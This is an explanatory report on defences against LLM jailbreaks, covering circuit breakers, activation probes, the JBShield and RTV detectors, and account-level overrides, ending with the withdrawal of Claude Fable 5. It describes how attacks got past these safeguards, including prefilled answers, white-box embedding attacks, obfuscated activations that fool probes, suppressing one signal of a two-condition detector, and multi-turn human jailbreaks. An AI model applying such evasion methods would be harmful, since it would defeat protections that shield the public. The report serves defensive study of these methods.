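The paper's technique is called representation rerouting ("representations" here means activations). It needs a set of harmful texts and a set of harmless ones. Zou and colleagues created the harmful set by having a language model without safety training write short harmful requests and answers in many categories. They removed any that closely resembled the questions they planned to use for testing. The harmless set contains ordinary conversations, plus questions that sound dangerous but aren't.

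If a model already refuses well, its training data needs two adjustments. If the harmful set contained only requests followed by harmful answers, the model might process them in a refusing state, and training would disrupt the wrong activations. Zou and colleagues therefore included harmful answers with the requests removed. They also added refusals to the harmless set to preserve the model's ability to refuse.

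With both adjustments in place, six attacks on Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, succeeded 2.5% of the time on average. The rate rose to 5.8% without the first adjustment and fell to 0.6% without the added refusals. But removing the refusals also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.0 to 7.7 out of ten, so the researchers kept them and accepted a slightly weaker defence.

Training starts from two identical copies of the chat model. One is frozen, meaning that its weights never change. The other gets a small number of extra weights, and training adjusts only those. Both copies process the same text, and the training program compares their activations at layers 10 and 20. Call the frozen copy's activation h_old and the trained copy's activation h_new. On harmful text, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

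harmful loss = ReLU(cos(h_old, h_new))

The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. ReLU turns any negative number into zero. Training therefore pushes the new activation away from the old one until the two are at right angles, and then stops pushing. On harmless text, the loss is the ordinary straight-line distance between the activations:

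harmless loss = ‖h_old − h_new‖

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how this works. Suppose that on a harmful text h_old is (3, 4), which has length 5, and h_new is (4, 3), which also has length 5. Then

cos(h_old, h_new) = (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96

The two activations are still almost parallel, so the loss is high. If h_new is (4, −3) instead, the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine and the loss are both 0. Changing h_new to (−3, −4) would lower the cosine to −1, but ReLU would keep the loss at 0.

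On harmless text, the loss is zero only if the activation stays the same, and it grows with the distance the activation moves. For example, the distance from (3, 4) to (4, 3) is about 1.4 and the distance to (4, −3) is about 7.1, so training penalises both changes, but the second more.

The total loss combines the two terms with weights that change during training:

total loss = α × (1 − t/2T) × harmful loss + α × (t/2T) × harmless loss

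Here t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and α is a constant. For Llama 3, α was 10 and T was 150. The weight on the harmful loss therefore falls from about 10 to 7.5 halfway through and 5 at the end, while the weight on the harmless loss rises from near 0 to 2.5 and then 5. The near-zero weight does little damage at first because the two copies begin with identical activations. As they drift apart, the harmless loss counts for more and keeps ordinary conversation close to what it was.

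Adding the circuit breakers took 20 minutes on one graphics processor. They don't increase the computation needed to run the model afterwards, whereas Anthropic's first filters increased it by almost a quarter.

The harmful loss pushes the activations away from one direction without specifying where they should go. As a result, the model typically begins a harmful answer and then switches to meaningless text before it reveals anything useful, instead of refusing politely. Sometimes the activations change sharply before the model writes its first word. Zou and colleagues suggest that a later version could steer the activations towards a refusal, or towards the token that ends an answer.

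The researchers also tried pushing the activations in random directions. For Llama 3, two versions of this method failed to train properly, and attacks on a third succeeded 9.7% of the time on average. For Mistral 7B, another small open-weight model, attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time with one random method, compared with 7.0% with rerouting, but the random method lowered the model's conversation score from 7.5 to 7.1.

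### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested both models on harmful requests from HarmBench. These are the attack success rates for some of the attacks, with and without circuit breakers:

| Attack | Mistral | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Rewriting by another AI model | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
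| Automated search for adversarial text | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Translation | 34.1% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Direct changes to the model's input numbers | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten settings | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

One of the largest improvements was against attackers who write the start of the model's answer themselves. These attacks exploit the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described. A refusal usually comes too late once the answer has begun, but a circuit breaker can still interrupt it.

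The researchers also compared their method with adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist a particular attack. A version of Mistral trained against automated search gave harmful answers to 7.8% of requests under that attack, a better result than with circuit breakers. But it gave harmful answers to 59.9% of requests that another AI model had rewritten, and to 46.9% when the attacker wrote the start of the answer. The models with circuit breakers had not been trained on any of these attacks, so their results are good evidence that the method generalises beyond its training examples.

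A circuit breaker's protection depended on which harms its training covered. When Zou and colleagues trained Llama 3 on one category of harm at a time, it resisted requests in that category best. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities in general, carried over to other harms better than training on cybercrime alone. A developer who wants a circuit breaker to cover drug trafficking should therefore include examples of it in the harmful set, because examples about weapons or hacking may not be enough.

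Circuit breakers also worked outside text conversations. On a model that can process images, they cut the success rate of attacks using deliberately altered pictures from 91% to 14%. In a test of AI agents, the attacker forced the model to begin its response by calling a particular tool. The model then carried out 82% of the harmful requests without circuit breakers and 14% with them.

Gray Swan AI's model, Cygnet, combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling Llama 3's activations. It gave no harmful answers under any of the attacks except direct changes to the input numbers, which succeeded 7.9% of the time.

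Some of these attacks search for weaknesses in the model they target, so the evaluation was harder than a purely static test. But nobody had designed them to defeat circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues limited their claims to conversations with a single request.

### What circuit breakers cost the user

Circuit breakers hardly changed the models' scores on tests of ability. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that a language model scores out of ten, Llama 3 fell from 8.05 to 8.00 and Mistral from 7.60 to 7.53. Llama 3's average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by half a point out of 100, and Mistral's stayed the same.

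*AnchorRep* (2026) casts some doubt on a published version of the defence. In its tests, the Llama 3 model with circuit breakers that Zou and colleagues released scored 7.20 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.44 for the original model, although safety training seldom makes a chatbot better at conversation. When the *AnchorRep* researchers trained their own version from the official recipe, it scored 0.18 points below the original model. They did not look for the cause of the difference. The loss is small, but anyone who tests only the released model may overestimate what the recipe achieves.

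The effect on harmless requests was larger. Zou and colleagues took 500 real requests from WildChat and counted refusals and answers that broke down into nonsense. With circuit breakers, the combined rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. They note that Claude 3 Opus, a leading model at the time, refused 20.6% of the same requests. Even so, Llama 3 would fail to properly answer four more of every hundred requests. That is about ten times the increase from the first practical version of Anthropic's filters, although the two tests used different models and requests.

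### Reading activations or changing them

A circuit breaker depends on recognisable activations, so a developer could leave the model unchanged and use a probe to detect those activations and stop harmful answers. Zou and colleagues tested this with the same training data. They set each probe's threshold so that it blocked about as many harmless requests as the circuit breakers did.

| Defence | Mistral | Llama 3 |
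|---|---|---|
| Safety training only | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Simple probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Probe with a small neural network | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.1% |

The figures are average attack success rates over five settings. The probes provided most of the improvement, and the better probe beat the circuit breakers in two of Mistral's five settings. A probe also lets the company replace a harmful answer with a clear message, while a circuit breaker may leave the user with gibberish. But the comparison favors the probes, because the attackers did not know about them and so did not try to fool them.

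### Attackers who have the weights

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports that Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler attacked both released models in 2024 with circuit breakers in mind and reached a 100% success rate. Schwinn and Geisler had white-box access and made only three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. Zou and colleagues had measured success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% with their own version of that attack, so their low figures were due more to the weakness of the attack than to the strength of the defence.

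Bailey, Serrano and colleagues also had white-box access in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024). For 95% of their test requests, one universal jailbreak got harmful answers from the Llama 3 model with circuit breakers. Several separate detectors also classified the activations behind these answers as harmless. This suggests that a circuit breaker may work like a hidden detector that disrupts the model only when the activations resemble those in its training examples. If so, an attacker who gets the same answer through different activations would not trigger it.

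The same researchers tested how many such routes there are. They let an attacker and a probe take turns. After each attack, they retrained the probe on all the attacks so far. The probe learned to recognise every old attack, but after more than 70 rounds the attacker could still find a new one. The researchers can't rule out that the probe would eventually win, but they saw no clear sign of it. This is strong evidence against the hope that harmful answers share one compact set of internal states.

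When Bailey and colleagues tried to conceal that a model was writing database code, the model still wrote the code but made more mistakes. An attacker who wants a long and exact procedure might therefore get a less accurate answer by evading the defence, although the researchers did not test this on weapons. Ordinary jailbreaks, which nobody had designed to fool a probe, were much easier to catch. The better probes usually detected at least 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless text.

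### Which results apply to a closed service?

The 100% and 95% success rates don't carry over directly to a closed service such as ChatGPT. Both attacks changed numbers inside the model that it normally computes from the words of the prompt. A chat window accepts only words, so an ordinary user can't make these changes. Zou and colleagues had called this kind of access unrealistically strong.

Bailey and colleagues also tried a version of their attack that used only text. It still required the model's word probabilities and the probe's score, which a company has no reason to show its users. They ran a separate search for each of 20 requests. The attack was less successful than the white-box version, but it partly fooled every probe they tried. An attacker without those numbers would have to learn from blocked answers alone, as the participants in Anthropic's bounties did.

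White-box results matter for closed services too, because they show that the trained model keeps its ability to write harmful answers. The remaining protection is the difficulty of finding words that lead to those answers. Attackers can search for such words on an open-weight model and then try them on other models, which often worked with the automated attacks of 2023.

The white-box results apply in full to open-weight models. This is unfortunate, because circuit breakers are the only added defence that stays with a downloaded model. *Deep Ignorance* found that they also do little to stop someone from retraining the model.

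### People who keep talking

Stronger evidence against circuit breakers in closed services comes from a test that needed no special access. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defences through an ordinary chat window. The red-teamers could send as many messages as they liked but could not see the model's weights, activations or word probabilities. They got harmful answers from Cygnet on 70.4% of 240 HarmBench requests.

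Up to three people independently tried each request, for at most 30 minutes each. An attempt counted as a success only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o judged the answer harmful. Successful attacks on Cygnet took an average of 16.5 minutes. Across the four defences, about 92% of the successful jailbreaks needed more than one message.

The red-teamers succeeded less often against the plainer Llama 3 model with circuit breakers than against Cygnet, although Cygnet had resisted the automated attacks better. Cygnet's extra training improved its results on those attacks but evidently didn't make it safer in conversation. Successful attacks on the plainer model were slightly quicker than those on Cygnet, averaging 13.9 minutes, so a defence that fails less often doesn't necessarily take longer to beat.

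These results show that circuit breakers on their own are a poor defence for a chatbot, since chatbots are built for conversation. They don't contradict the original paper, which covered only single requests. The 70.4% could be too low for a determined attacker, who would have more than 30 minutes and might care about only one request. But an amateur would probably have done worse, because most of the red-teamers had already tested at least three leading models for the models' developers. Li and colleagues worked at Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing. They ran the models without filters, so they measured circuit breakers as the only addition to safety training.

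*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, notes that the evidence for circuit breakers comes from selected models and attacks, and recommends testing them against persistent attackers.

### JBShield, a detector with two conditions

Researchers have continued to build defences that work on activations, and JBShield, from 2025, shows how they can fail. It examines the activations for each prompt without changing the model's weights. It uses about 30 harmless prompts, 30 harmful ones and 30 jailbreaks to calculate a "toxic" direction, which separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and a "jailbreak" direction, which separates jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. The detector then uses cosines to score a new prompt against each direction, and flags the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds.

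The detector can avoid many false alarms by requiring a prompt to score high on both the toxic and jailbreak directions. A plain harmful request should score high only on the toxic direction, and the model can refuse it without help. An oddly worded but innocent prompt might score high only on the jailbreak direction.

An attacker has to suppress only one of the two signs, because the detector is set off only when both scores pass their thresholds. If both thresholds are 0.5, a prompt that scores 0.8 and 0.9 sets off the detector, but one that scores 0.4 on the first sign gets through however high it scores on the second.

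JBShield's developers reported a 0% success rate even for attacks adapted to their defence, but they did not describe those attacks in detail or publish the code. Derya and Sunar designed their own adaptive attack, with white-box access to Llama 3 and full knowledge of the detector. In the best of five configurations, it produced a candidate jailbreak for 88 of 100 requests. Of these, 47 (53.4%) got past the detector and drew a harmful answer. The jailbreak score was above its threshold every time, but the toxic score was always below its own, so the detector flagged none of them.

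JBShield's second component adjusts the model's activations to restore the refusal. With this component also running, the attack success rate fell to 30.7%. Derya and Sunar then recalibrated the detector with 10 to 50 examples of each kind, and attacks on it succeeded 43.6% to 64.1% of the time. More examples did not reliably help, which suggests that the fault is in the detector's rule, not its settings.

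Any cascade can have the same weakness, because an attacker who fools the first detector does not need to fool the second. Anthropic reduces this risk in its newest system by making the first stage, a probe, very sensitive.

### The rebuilt defence

Derya and Sunar noticed that their successful jailbreaks produced an unusual pattern of activations across the model's layers. At the layer they had attacked, the activations fell between those of harmless and harmful prompts. In deeper layers, they moved towards those of harmful prompts. The activations of ordinary prompts, whether harmless or harmful, were more consistent from layer to layer.

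Their new detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), looks for this inconsistency. It uses the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. For the last five tokens of a prompt, it calculates the cosine between the activation and the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32. This gives 15 numbers, which Derya and Sunar call a fingerprint. RTV then measures how far the fingerprint is from the average harmless one and from the average harmful one:

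d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the prompt's fingerprint, μ is the average fingerprint of a group, and Σ describes how much the 15 numbers usually vary and how they vary together. The formula, known as the Mahalanobis distance, measures how unusual the difference between f and μ is. Suppose a fingerprint had only two numbers, each averaging 0.2 in harmless prompts, and that the first typically varied by 0.1 and the second by 0.01. If the numbers varied independently, a prompt with (0.3, 0.2) would be at distance 1, which is normal, while one with (0.2, 0.3) would be at distance 10, which is very unusual.

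The final score is the smaller of the two distances, so RTV flags a prompt only if the prompt resembles neither group. RTV deliberately lets plain harmful requests through and relies on the model to refuse them. It needs no examples of jailbreaks. Derya and Sunar set the threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts.

RTV detected all 164 jailbreaks collected from attacks on JBShield. This was a static test, because those attacks were aimed at a different detector. The researchers then designed two new attacks with full knowledge of RTV, including its threshold and the averages it uses. The better one succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. With a sample this small, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 14%.

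The paper attributes the low rate to a conflict between the attacker's aims. It argues that suppressing the refusal requires moving the activations away from the refusal direction, while producing a harmless fingerprint requires moving them toward it. This explanation needs checking because the paper's signs are inconsistent. The paper defines the refusal direction as the harmful average minus the harmless average, which should give harmful prompts the higher cosines, but in its plots the harmless prompts have the higher cosines. If the plotted direction really runs from harmful to harmless, suppressing the refusal and looking harmless would require the same movement, and something else would have to explain the low rate.

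RTV did less well against some older attacks. It caught every example from five of nine standard types, but only 58% of the jailbreaks that another AI model had written in natural language and 72% of those from another automated method. JBShield caught 77% and 97% respectively, though it had been given examples of each type. Fluent jailbreaks produce activations close to those of harmless prompts, so Derya and Sunar expect any detector of this kind to struggle with them.

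False alarms are a bigger obstacle to using RTV in a product, because a 5% false positive rate is far too high for a system that blocks answers. When a stricter threshold cut that rate to 1%, RTV caught only 81% of the jailbreaks it had caught at 5%. It might still be useful as the first stage of a cascade.

Derya and Sunar tested RTV only on Llama 3 8B and only against attackers who add text to a prompt. They leave open whether it would withstand someone who can change the numbers inside the model, which is how Bailey and colleagues defeated another detector based on Mahalanobis distance. Derya and Sunar were also testing their own defence, and other people may find better attacks. But they published the results of adaptive attacks along with the defence, which Zou and colleagues had not done in the same way for circuit breakers. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) applies a similar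 standard to combinations of defences. It uses attackers who know what they face and identifies the one defence it could not test adaptively.

### Who uses circuit breakers?

At least one developer has deployed circuit breakers. Gray Swan AI offered Cygnet, a model that used them, through an API in 2024, and Li and colleagues attacked it there with the company's permission. Cygnet also used other methods to control activations, so its record doesn't show how much the circuit breakers contributed.

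Anthropic and OpenAI have both described using probes in their products. Those descriptions don't show whether either company also trains its models with circuit breakers. Users would see no sign of circuit breakers except an occasional garbled answer. Probes are easier to update, because changing a circuit breaker means retraining part of the chat model and then checking that nothing else has become worse.

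A company could also combine a circuit breaker with a probe. Zou and colleagues found that a working circuit breaker changes the activations so sharply that software can detect it. The company could use a probe to detect that change, then stop the answer before it turns into nonsense and tell the user why.

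## What can overrides do when the model and its filters fail?

An override changes what the user can get from a model without changing the model itself. Some overrides act within moments of an alarm, while others follow days or weeks of investigation. The slower ones tend to affect more people. Software usually triggers the fast ones, and the company's staff decide on the rest. In June 2026, however, the US government forced a company to withdraw a model from the market.

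### Stopping the answer or changing the model

The quickest override is for an output filter to cut off the response, though the user keeps whatever has already appeared on the screen. The first half of a long procedure may be useless without the rest, but a short answer, such as the name of a chemical, may be complete before the filter reacts.

A company can also pass the request to a weaker model, so a programmer whose request was flagged by mistake still gets an answer. In July 2026 Anthropic began sending cybersecurity requests flagged on Claude Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8 and notifying the user, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, describes a similar switch to GPT-5.2.

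Switching to a weaker model only denies an attacker the help that the stronger model can give and the weaker one can't. If Opus 4.8 gives the same help, the switch doesn't stop the attacker. A jailbreak that gets past the filter won't trigger the switch. OpenAI expects rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic, but that estimate is about inconvenience to users and doesn't measure how much misuse the switch prevents.

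### Ending the conversation

Many jailbreaks need several messages, so ending the conversation removes the context an attacker has built up. In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation in its consumer apps when a user persisted with harmful or abusive requests. Anthropic developed the feature mainly out of concern for the model's possible welfare. The user could still start a new conversation immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

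This is a borderline case of an override, because the app closes the conversation but the model decides when. Relying on the model's decision is a serious weakness against jailbreaks, since a model that an attacker has talked into helping is unlikely to treat the conversation as abusive.

A fixed limit on conversation length doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Microsoft capped conversations with its Bing chatbot at five turns in February 2023, after long sessions had produced strange and hostile replies. Such a cap would hinder jailbreaks that escalate slowly, but it would also interrupt anyone using a chatbot for a long task. Five turns would still have been enough for the Cisco researchers who reportedly got information about biological weapons from three chatbots.

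### Closing the account

The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests were about poisons. ChatGPT gave instructions that a high school student could follow, and experts in biology and terrorism later judged some of the exchanges "deadly accurate" (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities.

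It is unclear how many people received usable instructions. Glavcom's *ChatGPT видавав інструкції зі створення біозброї сотням користувачів*, a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, puts the number in the hundreds. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that hundreds asked and some got step-by-step guides, which fits Pearl's account better.

In either case, the bans could not take back the answers ChatGPT had already given. A company can delete a conversation from its own servers, but it can't delete the notes a user has kept. The suspension in GAO's tests also came after the investigators had what they wanted.

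The Decoder adds that OpenAI executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. That is a legitimate concern, but a company with a more permissive model has to rely more on catching misuse afterwards.

### Should the company tell the police?

OpenAI says it contacts the police only if a threat is both credible and imminent. US law doesn't require AI companies to report most requests about poisons or biological weapons, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, so each company decides when to suspend an account or call the police.

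A person who asks for a poison recipe without mentioning a victim or a date may not meet OpenAI's test, and a careful poisoner would mention neither. If the company bans that person without telling anyone, it can no longer see what they do next. If they move to another chatbot, its operator won't know about the earlier requests.

Automatic reporting would also harm innocent people. Novelists ask about poisons, and so do parents whose child has swallowed something. If police received every such conversation, they would learn a great deal about innocent people and might overlook the few dangerous ones. But specialists could read a few hundred cases individually, so the volume alone doesn't justify reporting none of them. OpenAI may have reviewed each case and found no credible threat, but this is unclear from the coverage of the investigation.

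### Making repeated tries expensive

Bans are more useful against people who are still looking for a jailbreak, because each failed try gives the company a chance to notice them. Suppose a try succeeds with probability p, and the company detects each failed try with probability q and closes the account at once. If the tries are independent, then

chance of success before a ban = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

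Suppose each jailbreak attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the company detects 10% of failed attempts and bans the account each time. An attacker then has about a 9% chance of succeeding before a given account is banned, and would use about 11 accounts on average. If the company detects half of the failed attempts, the chance falls to about 2% and the average rises to about 50 accounts. Without bans, a patient attacker would almost certainly succeed from a single account.

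How much this deters anyone depends on how hard it is to replace an account. That takes almost no effort if an account needs only an email address, and some effort if it needs a phone number and a payment card. The formula also overstates how well the defence works, because attackers apply what they learn from failures to the next account, and someone who gets a working jailbreak from a friend may never make a failed attempt.

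A banned user can also switch to another chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, people sent similar requests about biological threats to Claude, Gemini and Grok. The Decoder mentions a study that found terrorist groups already use every major chatbot.

The coverage of the poison cases includes no figure for how many banned users returned under another name. The number of accounts a company closes is a poor substitute, since it rises each time the same person returns and is banned again. Better measures would be the time between the first harmful answer a user receives and the ban, and the share of banned users who resume the same activity elsewhere. That share would be difficult to measure unless companies cooperated.

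### What the logs can reveal

Stored conversations let investigators connect events that look unremarkable on their own. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. The operators combined their own ChatGPT prompts with an automated chatbot. A filter might not flag a single flirtatious message, but the same story from many accounts is evidence of a scam.

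Investigators can also use logs to find activity outside the chatbot. In another case in the same report, a user described tactics for targeting critics of China, and OpenAI then found online activity around the world that was consistent with some of those tactics. A refusal alone would not have uncovered this activity.

Logs also help developers make repairs. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 so that it can study jailbreaks and quickly stop successful attacks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that the policy has "real costs" for it with customers. A law firm or hospital may be unable to accept a service that keeps confidential text for a month, even if nobody reads it.

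According to Glavcom, OpenAI scans conversations and passes threats against other people to its staff, who may inform the police. Users who know this may avoid asking about drugs, abuse or their own violent thoughts, even when an answer would help them. Storing conversations for less time and strictly limiting who can read them would reduce the harm to privacy, but would also make a patient attacker harder to trace.

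Monitoring also leads to wrongful suspensions. The earlier arithmetic on false alarms showed that closing accounts after one alarm could punish many innocent people for each guilty one. A wrongly suspended user may lose saved work, and a business built on the model may stop functioning. Human review and a quick appeal would reduce the damage. Counting successful appeals would understate the number of mistakes, since some people never appeal.

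### Reserving dangerous abilities for approved users

A company can limit an ability before anyone misuses it. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's internal safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

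OpenAI therefore restricted Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reports that the group includes the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. When the model came out two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that a larger group of approved customers in OpenAI's Daybreak programme can use it for common defensive tasks.

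OpenAI decides who qualifies and says it considers factors including the applicant's identity, trustworthiness, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Approved users must still follow the company's usage policies. OpenAI plans to expand access once it is confident that Astra helps defenders while keeping the risks down. It also has a commercial reason to do so, as Fortune describes sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream.

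Governments can also ask for such limits. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government asked OpenAI to restrict its earlier GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

Checking users reduces false alarms and gives the company someone to hold responsible. But a criminal can steal an approved user's login, and an approved employee can misuse theirs. Checking users also doesn't help if the model exceeds its instructions while working for an honest user. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that OpenAI's extra safety work on Astra was also meant to address this danger.

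Restricting an ability also doesn't necessarily remove it from the public version of a model. Daybreak users in OpenAI's Codex app can switch on a setting that reduces refusals, which suggests that they differ from other users partly in how readily the model refuses their requests. A good enough jailbreak might get an ordinary user past the same refusals. This possibility was central to the dispute over Claude Fable 5.

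### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On June 12 the US Department of Commerce imposed export controls on both. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using them inside or outside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security but gave no specifics about the concern.

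A jailbreak played a part in the order. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify flaws in software. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Amazon is said to have told Anthropic first, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed it with US officials. His concerns were reportedly about the most advanced models in general. The government was already in conflict with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, but ITPro links this order to the Amazon report.

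The administration presented the ban as temporary. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return to general release. Officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse in the meantime.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave an attacker nothing new. It found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The exploit code made this later account less reassuring than Anthropic's first statement, which had mentioned only the discovery of minor, previously known flaws.

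Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". A jailbreak can therefore get past the filters and unlock only these requests. Anthropic says this is what the Amazon technique did, because it produced routine defensive work. To outsiders, though, a small hole in the barrier between Fable and Mythos might look like the first sign of a larger one, and on June 12 the government may not have known whether it was.

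People have also made unverified claims on social media to have universal jailbreaks for Fable 5. A screenshot of one forbidden answer can't show that a method works across a whole domain, and the poster may have left out many failed attempts. Anthropic said on both June 12 and June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It has an interest in saying so, but it also predicted that somebody would probably find one.

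### What changed before Fable 5 returned

The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. In the other cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a variation. The new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. Users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

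The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and The Record reports that the center's researchers endorsed the result. Their endorsement is useful outside support for the strength of the filters, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's separate claim that other models could do everything in the Amazon report.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It opened a programme for outside researchers to report cyber jailbreaks and began forming a team to monitor reports around the clock.

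Anthropic started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The proposed scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two criteria. It might score higher on ease of use, since it amounted to asking the model to review and repair code.

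A scale like this could help a government decide whether to withdraw a model or wait for a better filter. But companies would be helping to write the standard for withdrawing their own models, so someone independent should do the scoring.

Withdrawing Fable 5 stopped all new use of it, including use through unreported jailbreaks, but couldn't undo what people had done with it in its first three days. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the withdrawal also did little to keep attackers from getting the help described in the Amazon report, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were still available. Security teams lost access to Mythos 5, and the public lost a model that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

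The government's order was aimed only at foreign nationals, so Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had known who they were. Collecting identity documents from every user would make future bans more precise but would considerably reduce privacy. Anthropic argues that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. A rule that let officials act immediately but required them to give the company their evidence within a few days would preserve most of the speed and make an 18-day mistake less likely.

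### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because it ran on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and Pearl notes that techniques also exist for removing such a model's refusals.

Restrictions on a closed model may also lose their value as others copy its abilities. Others can do this by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, sometimes secretly. Pearl, a journalist, worries that an uncensored model could have the abilities of today's restricted models in perhaps two years. If that guess is roughly right, withdrawing a closed model only delays access to its abilities, as strong filters do.
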